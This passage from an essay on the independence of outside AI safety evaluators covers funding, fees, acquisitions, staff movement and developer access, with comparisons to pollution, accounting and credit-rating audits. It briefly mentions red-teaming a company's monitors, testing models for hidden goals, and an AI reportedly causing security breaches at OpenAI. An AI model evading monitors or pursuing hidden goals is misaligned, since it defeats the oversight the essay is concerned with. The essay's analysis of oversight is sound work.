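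This overlap could grow. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which the essay values at up to $37.8 billion. One percent of that would give outside evaluators $378 million, more than five times what METR raised in its record half-year. METR's rule would bar direct gifts from a founder. It is less clear what METR should do if a founder gave to a foundation that then independently chose to fund METR.

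### Fees from the company examined

Apollo Research generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo refuses pay that depends on the result, takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and bars anyone with a financial interest in an organization from working on that organization's evaluation.

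Banning pay that depends on the result prevents the crudest kind of pressure. But evaluators still know that a company that dislikes their report can hire someone else next time.

FAR.AI charges developers market rates too, because it does not want its donors to subsidize private companies. That is a reasonable objection to METR's approach, in which charities pay for work that a rich company could easily afford. But FAR.AI limits its income from for-profit developers to 10% of its revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. If two companies each supplied half of that 10%, losing one would cost FAR.AI 5% of its income. An evaluator that earned 60% of its income equally from three developers would lose 20% if one left, and might have to dismiss staff.

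The limit protects FAR.AI's judgment more than it helps the public, because FAR.AI often signs confidentiality agreements that prevent it from commenting on tests of unreleased models. It still keeps the right to publish what it learns if this reveals nothing confidential, and it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights.

### Investors and product sales

Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, which let it sell shares. The venture capital firm 50Y led the company's first investment round, and other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, according to Apollo Research. The money was for building products, starting with its monitoring software. Donors still support its governance work and some of its research.

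Investors cannot take back their money, but they can refuse to invest again, and they will usually want the company to grow. Apollo therefore reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and has a mandate to put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six seats, Apollo will reserve a second seat for a mission director. Either way, mission directors would hold a third of the seats, so the other directors could outvote them if decisions need only a simple majority.

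Apollo's software products create a more immediate conflict. Apollo is giving priority to customers that build or use the most advanced agents, so a developer it evaluates could also become a software customer. Apollo's 2025 rules forbid separate grants and investments from such a developer, but a software subscription is neither. A large subscription would still conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an evaluator have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. Apollo runs its product team separately from its researchers, which should help, though both belong to the same company.

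### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. Audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably made up the results.

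Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a two-year reform with four parts:

- **Random assignment:** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor by lot, so auditors could not win its business by being lenient.
- **Central payment:** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit from a common pool. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
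- **Rechecks:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a pollutant was within the legal limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the factories in the reform, so the improvement did not come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

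Factories in the reform also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate reports. Its exact size is uncertain because a few comparison factories had extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine.

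The experiment cannot isolate the effect of central payment, because the factories got all the changes as a package. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this incentive had some effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues doubted that higher pay would have done much without rechecks, since auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing results.

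Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. Factories now pay a fixed fee, but a computer program selects their auditors, so paying them no longer gives the factories power over them.

### How much of this would work for AI?

The basic lesson probably applies to AI, because evaluators of AI companies also have a reason to please whoever chooses them. Suppose three evaluators have a 10%, 30% and 60% chance of missing a serious problem. A developer that knew this and wanted a clean report would hire the third, leaving a 60% chance that the problem is missed. If a regulator chose the evaluator at random, that chance would fall to about 33%.

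That example treats evaluators as interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified for the same work. In AI, a lottery might assign biologists to study loss of control. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. A METR team spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and replacing such a team every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to do a lot of work to learn about a client, though this gives the auditor more time to become sympathetic to the client.

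An evaluator has more to lose from upsetting an AI company because there are so few of them. In Gujarat, an audit team could examine up to 15 factories a year, so each factory was a small part of its business. An evaluator shut out by one of four leading developers loses access to a quarter of the companies it was set up to study. Having few auditors may help in one way, because each has a more valuable reputation to protect. But Duflo and colleagues point to recent American history as evidence that even very concentrated audit markets don't reliably produce accurate reports without oversight.

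Rechecks would be harder too. With a 20% chance of a recheck on each reading, an auditor who falsified ten readings would face at least one recheck with probability

1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 89%

An AI evaluator that did two large assessments a year would have only a 36% chance of facing a recheck that year. With so few assessments to choose from, a regulator might have to recheck part of each one.

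The regulator would also have to choose parts of the evaluation to recheck that have a definite answer. A second team could repeat an attack on a company's monitors, or reread a random sample of transcripts. But it could not test a model for a hidden goal the way a chemist measures smoke from a boiler. If two teams disagreed about whether a model had one, the regulator would not know which team to pay for accuracy. Paying evaluators for each problem they found would avoid having to decide who was right, but it would encourage false alarms.

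Better reports might not change what AI companies do, either. Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory or cut off its electricity, and the factories with the most to lose cut their pollution. A developer that gets a bad report from a voluntary assessment mostly risks embarrassment.

### Money and access

Developers don't pay METR, but they give it large amounts of free computing, which it uses for its evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes acknowledged that free access to models creates a conflicting incentive. A well-funded evaluator could avoid this conflict for released models by paying the public price, but it couldn't buy access to unreleased models or a company's training records, because those are not for sale.

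METR had independent funding for its four-company study in early 2026, yet it let companies leave without public disclosure, partly because it needed good relationships with them. Because it refused payment, it had less to lose financially when it published a harsh review of Anthropic's reasoning later that spring. But Anthropic could still have responded by showing METR less the next time.

Under Gujarat's old system, the law required factories to submit audits, and a factory that refused could lose its water and electricity. Auditors therefore had access, but they still filed false reports because the factories chose and paid them. A law that guaranteed AI evaluators access but let developers pick the evaluator could also lead to false reports.

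A legislature could deal with both problems by giving evaluators a right of access, charging developers a fixed fee and having a regulator assign the work. Evaluators would then have a reason to please the regulator instead of the developers. That is an improvement if the regulator wants accurate reports, but an agency that had promised the public that AI was under control might not want them.

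## Could AI companies, consultancies or governments take the work over?

AI companies, consultancies and governments already do some of the work of outside safety organizations, and each could take on more. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, whose tools test AI applications for weaknesses, and in September Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The public may lose nothing if whoever takes over the work is competent and free to publish what they find. It would lose most if developers stopped giving outsiders access, because then nobody independent could audit them.

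### When a takeover costs the public something

An outside group can give up a line of work without much loss if someone else continues it. After Apollo Research's interpretability team disbanded, for example, the team's former leader went on developing similar methods at Goodfire.

A more competent successor can leave the public worse off. Suppose an outside group finds 8 of the 10 serious faults in a company's safeguards and publishes all 8. A consultancy then replaces the group and finds 9, but its contract lets it publish only 3. The company can fix one more fault, so its safeguards may improve. But everyone else learns about 3 faults instead of 8, and a regulator who relied on published reports would think the safeguards had improved much more than they had.

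### Developers copy the methods

Developers have copied outside groups' methods for years, often with the groups' encouragement. METR wanted developers to be able to run its tests, and Anthropic's Petri tool can now run behavioral comparisons like those Apollo Research published in 2024.

How much an outside group loses when developers take over its work depends on why they were using it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions for outsiders: checking a developer's own tests, examining a model with different methods, and supplying expertise and staff that the developer lacks. A developer that hires its own virologists no longer needs outside ones. But checking its own tests gives other people no new reason to believe the results. The Forum suggests, for instance, that outsiders could repeat a company's tests when it reports that its model fell just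 short of a danger threshold.

The Forum, which represents the developers, says that outside assessments complement internal ones rather than replace them. But it lets developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, so a company could follow this advice and still give outsiders very little to do.

### Developers hire the staff

Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI before he led Anthropic's stress-testing team, and Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic from one of the field's largest funders. Others have moved from AI companies to outside organizations. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, sits on Apollo Research's board. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives another example, Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI who now runs Guidelight. These cases are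 too few to show which direction is more common.

Bak-Coleman, a critic of the AI Evaluator Forum, thinks this movement of staff between developers and the Forum's members makes the members less independent than they claim. The concern is fair, but a ban on former developer employees would exclude many of the people who best understand how a developer works.

A job offer can affect an evaluation before the evaluator changes jobs. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is assessing. During the assessment, she offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus equity. AEF-1, the Forum's standard, has a check on evaluators' employment, but Bak-Coleman points out that it misses pending offers, recent jobs and past consulting.

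Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. These would make it harder for a company to reward a friendly evaluator with a job. They would also slow hiring in a field already short of experts, which would be hard on a group with only a dozen staff.

### Developers buy the organization or hire it as a contractor

#### Goodfire

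OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that the talks were about "a possible acquisition or partnership" and that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had worked at OpenAI. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic.

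According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly declined to be bought by OpenAI because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. But in November it agreed to help monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, so OpenAI got some of what it wanted without buying the company.

This is better for the public than a sale, because Goodfire can still work with other developers and publish some of what it learns. If OpenAI owned Goodfire, nobody could treat its work on Anthropic's or Google's models as independent.

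#### Promptfoo and Trail of Bits

Promptfoo, founded in 2024, makes tools for red-teaming AI applications. More than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies were using them by the time OpenAI agreed to buy the company, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* gives its valuation as about $119 million, a small fraction of what OpenAI considered paying for Goodfire. OpenAI said it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, once the purchase was final.

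Promptfoo served businesses that build on AI models and did not check OpenAI's safety claims for the public, so the deal did not remove an auditor. But it put OpenAI in charge of a tool that, according to Sacra, also tests models from Anthropic, Google, Mistral and others. OpenAI could let support for its rivals' models decline, or favor tests on which its own models do well.

OpenAI promised to continue the open-source project. The license also lets other people copy and modify the code, so someone else could continue from an earlier version if OpenAI neglected the tool. An audit team is much harder to copy because much of its value comes from its staff's experience and the access that companies give them.

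OpenAI also held preliminary talks in October 2026 about acquiring Trail of Bits, which finds and fixes security flaws in open-source programs, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. OpenAI's motive seems to have been commercial, since it was trying to build a large cybersecurity business. A purchase like this can reduce the supply of independent testers even if the buyer doesn't want to silence them.

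Apollo Research has shareholders who could sell it, but METR, Transluce and SecureBio do not. A nonprofit can still become a contractor if it comes to depend on one developer's fees.

### Consultancies win the audits

The consultancy Accenture entered the field by buying Faculty, a British AI company with more than 400 staff, in a deal it announced in January 2026. Faculty had already checked the safety of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, according to Tech.eu's *UK AI firm Faculty to be acquired by consulting giant Accenture* (2026). It now leads Accenture's work at Anthropic, which includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards, much as METR and Apollo Research do.

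Accenture can hire many more people than a nonprofit, and Anthropic values the firm's knowledge of how businesses use AI. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, so investors apparently liked the deal too.

Accenture's independence is much more doubtful. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. On any ordinary reading, Accenture fails the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that an embedded evaluator have no other significant business with the company it evaluates.

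Accenture may be under less financial pressure than a small evaluator. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year. Even if it received all $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years, that would be about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. Losing a major client would probably be much harder for Apollo Research. But Accenture has more to lose in its main business, which includes helping companies adopt AI, because a damning report on Claude could put off those customers.

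When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged part of the problem, saying that pooled or government money would be a better way to fund evaluators but that no such system existed yet. A month later, it wrote that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Accenture has not replaced the specialists at Anthropic so far, since METR and SecureBio work there too. The large firms would have a better chance of winning most of the work if audits came to consist mainly of comparing records with promises, because they already have thousands of people who know how to do that. A consultancy could also carry out a "checkbox exercise" very efficiently, but Brundage and colleagues warn against letting audits become one.

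### Governments do the work themselves

Governments could take over much of the testing they now buy. Britain's AI Security Institute already covers more subjects than most outside groups, and the EU will keep the tests its contractors write. But Brundage and colleagues think it would be a mistake to rely entirely on governments, which may lack expertise, staff and speed.

Only a government can compel a company to cooperate, so official evaluators could audit companies more deeply than a nonprofit that has to ask permission. But the British institute does not rank developers, and the American center tests some models in classified settings. If official tests replaced outside ones, the public might know less about AI risks even if officials knew more.

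### AI systems make testing cheap

AI systems already do much of the tedious work in evaluations, such as acting out test scenarios and reading transcripts. Whether this makes evaluators unnecessary depends on how much of their work is tedious. Suppose an assessment takes ten weeks. Running tests and reading transcripts takes six, and negotiating access, interviewing employees and interpreting the results takes the other four. If AI did the first part ten times as fast, the whole assessment would take

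6 ÷ 10 + 4 = 4.6 weeks

The evaluator would save more than half the time but would still be needed for most of what remained. Making the tests a hundred times as fast would only cut the total to about 4.1 weeks. AI would also have to take over the interviews and the judgment to bring it much lower.

Cheaper testing could even help small groups by letting them do about twice as many assessments with the same staff. The groups most at risk are those whose main product is a test that anyone can now build. A company also has a conflict of interest when it supplies the system used to examine it, as happened in the Hugging Face investigation, so someone independent has to check the work.

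### Developers withdraw access

Outsiders cannot audit most safety claims from public documents alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages missing from the public version. METR also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Without this material, METR could have criticized Anthropic's published argument but would have had much less evidence about whether it was true.

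A developer can weaken outside evaluators without shutting them out completely. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage. A company that agrees to one assessment under a standard can still refuse the next.

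Developers have some reason to be cautious about giving evaluators access. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information, but a developer could fairly ask an evaluator to improve its security before sharing model weights or training methods.

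So far, developers have been giving outside evaluators more access. In early 2026 four developers let METR test their best internal models, and in the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI brought evaluators inside their companies. But they gave this access in a year of alarming incidents and public promises, and they may allow less when fewer people are watching.

### What happened in auditing and credit rating

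Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies also began as outsiders who checked other companies' claims. Both became permanent industries because laws and regulations created demand for them, and both later failed badly at the job.

#### Financial audits

The US Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold shares to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant, so those companies could no longer choose to go without an audit. The law gave accountants steady work through booms, recessions and changes of government.

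Companies still chose and paid their own auditors. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work for Enron. It approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt. An auditor that also does other work for a client risks losing both sources of income if it objects to the accounts.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice. Its clients moved to other firms, and audits went on. But only four large firms were left, down from eight in the 1980s, and they now audit nearly all of the largest American companies. If a regulator put another one out of business, those companies would have very little choice of auditor.

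In response to Enron, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would have to decide whether a firm in Accenture's position could be an auditor.

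#### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. They originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the borrowers. Regulators had written ratings into the rules on which investments banks and other institutions could hold, so a borrower often needed a good rating whether or not investors trusted it. Three agencies came to issue more than 90% of ratings.

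Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank selling mortgage securities could choose whichever agency would rate them most generously. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities to which it had given its top rating in 2006. The rules kept all three major agencies in business through the crisis but did not make their ratings accurate.

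#### Where the comparison fails

Accountants check past transactions against detailed standards, while AI evaluators may have to judge how a model will behave in situations nobody has seen, using methods that experts still dispute. Evaluators' mistakes are also harder to discover than those of credit rating agencies. When a borrower with a top rating defaults, the rating was probably wrong, but a model can have a dangerous fault for years without causing an accident.

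AI evaluators also have far fewer potential clients. A large accounting firm has thousands, so it can usually afford to lose one.

On the other hand, some of the leading AI evaluators get most of their money from donations, so an angry developer cannot cut off their income. Neither of the older industries had many firms funded this way.

### What each kind of work needs

| Work | What it needs to survive | Greatest threat |
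|---|---|---|
| **Comparing developers** | Public models, money for computing, and trust that the tests are fair; private access for unreleased models | Developers copy the methods |
| **Auditing claims** | Private access, expert staff and trust; a legal duty on developers would make the access more secure | Developers withdraw access |
| **Tracking commitments** | Published policies, a little money, and trust; disclosure laws help | AI makes it cheap for anyone to do |
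| **Serving governments** | Public money, laws that create a need for evaluations, and officials' trust | Governments do it themselves |

Commitment tracking is the work that others could take over with the least risk to the public. An AI system can compare two versions of a policy in minutes, and a journalist or a rival nonprofit could check the result. SaferAI might lose some of its work, but companies would find it harder to change their policies unnoticed. This assumes that companies keep publishing detailed policies, which they may not do unless a law requires it.

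Comparisons of public models could also continue without any one group, since anyone can repeat them. But audits require access from developers. If developers withdrew that access from METR and gave it to nobody else, no other outsider could continue the work, even with enough money and computing power.

### How the role could last

Developers can copy an outside group's tests and hire its staff, but they can't copy its independence. Once a company owns an evaluator, outsiders have less reason to believe the evaluator's reports, and a new independent group could take its place. Careful developers would still find it useful to have an evaluator that outsiders believe.

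New groups could also be cheap to start. AI systems can run many of the tests, METR and others publish their methods, and former employees of developers bring expertise. Illinois' audit law could give some of these groups steady work from 2028. If a developer then replaced a critical evaluator with a friendlier one, the critics could explain publicly what had changed.

All of this depends on customers or regulators caring whether an evaluator is independent. If they accept any respectable firm's approval, a developer has little reason to choose the evaluator most likely to embarrass it.

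### How it could fail while evaluation grows

Outside groups could lose the role without anyone intending it. Under the White House Accord, a developer promises to work with an independent evaluator, but it could choose a large firm that it pays and that also uses its products. Officials who know the firm from other work may accept this choice. When lawmakers write licensing rules, they may require the insurance, security and staff that large firms already have. METR and Apollo Research could still publish critical research, but with less access and less influence on what developers do.

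If AI companies, consultancies or governments took over the work, there would be more evaluators, reports and money, but possibly less scrutiny. Credit rating went wrong in roughly this way, and the largest sum yet announced for embedded evaluation already involves a consultancy with other business at stake.

This argument is weakest in assuming that a large firm will do worse work. Faculty was testing frontier models before Accenture bought it and may do the job well. If Faculty publishes findings that hurt Anthropic and Anthropic keeps employing it, the public may not lose much even if the specialists lose business.
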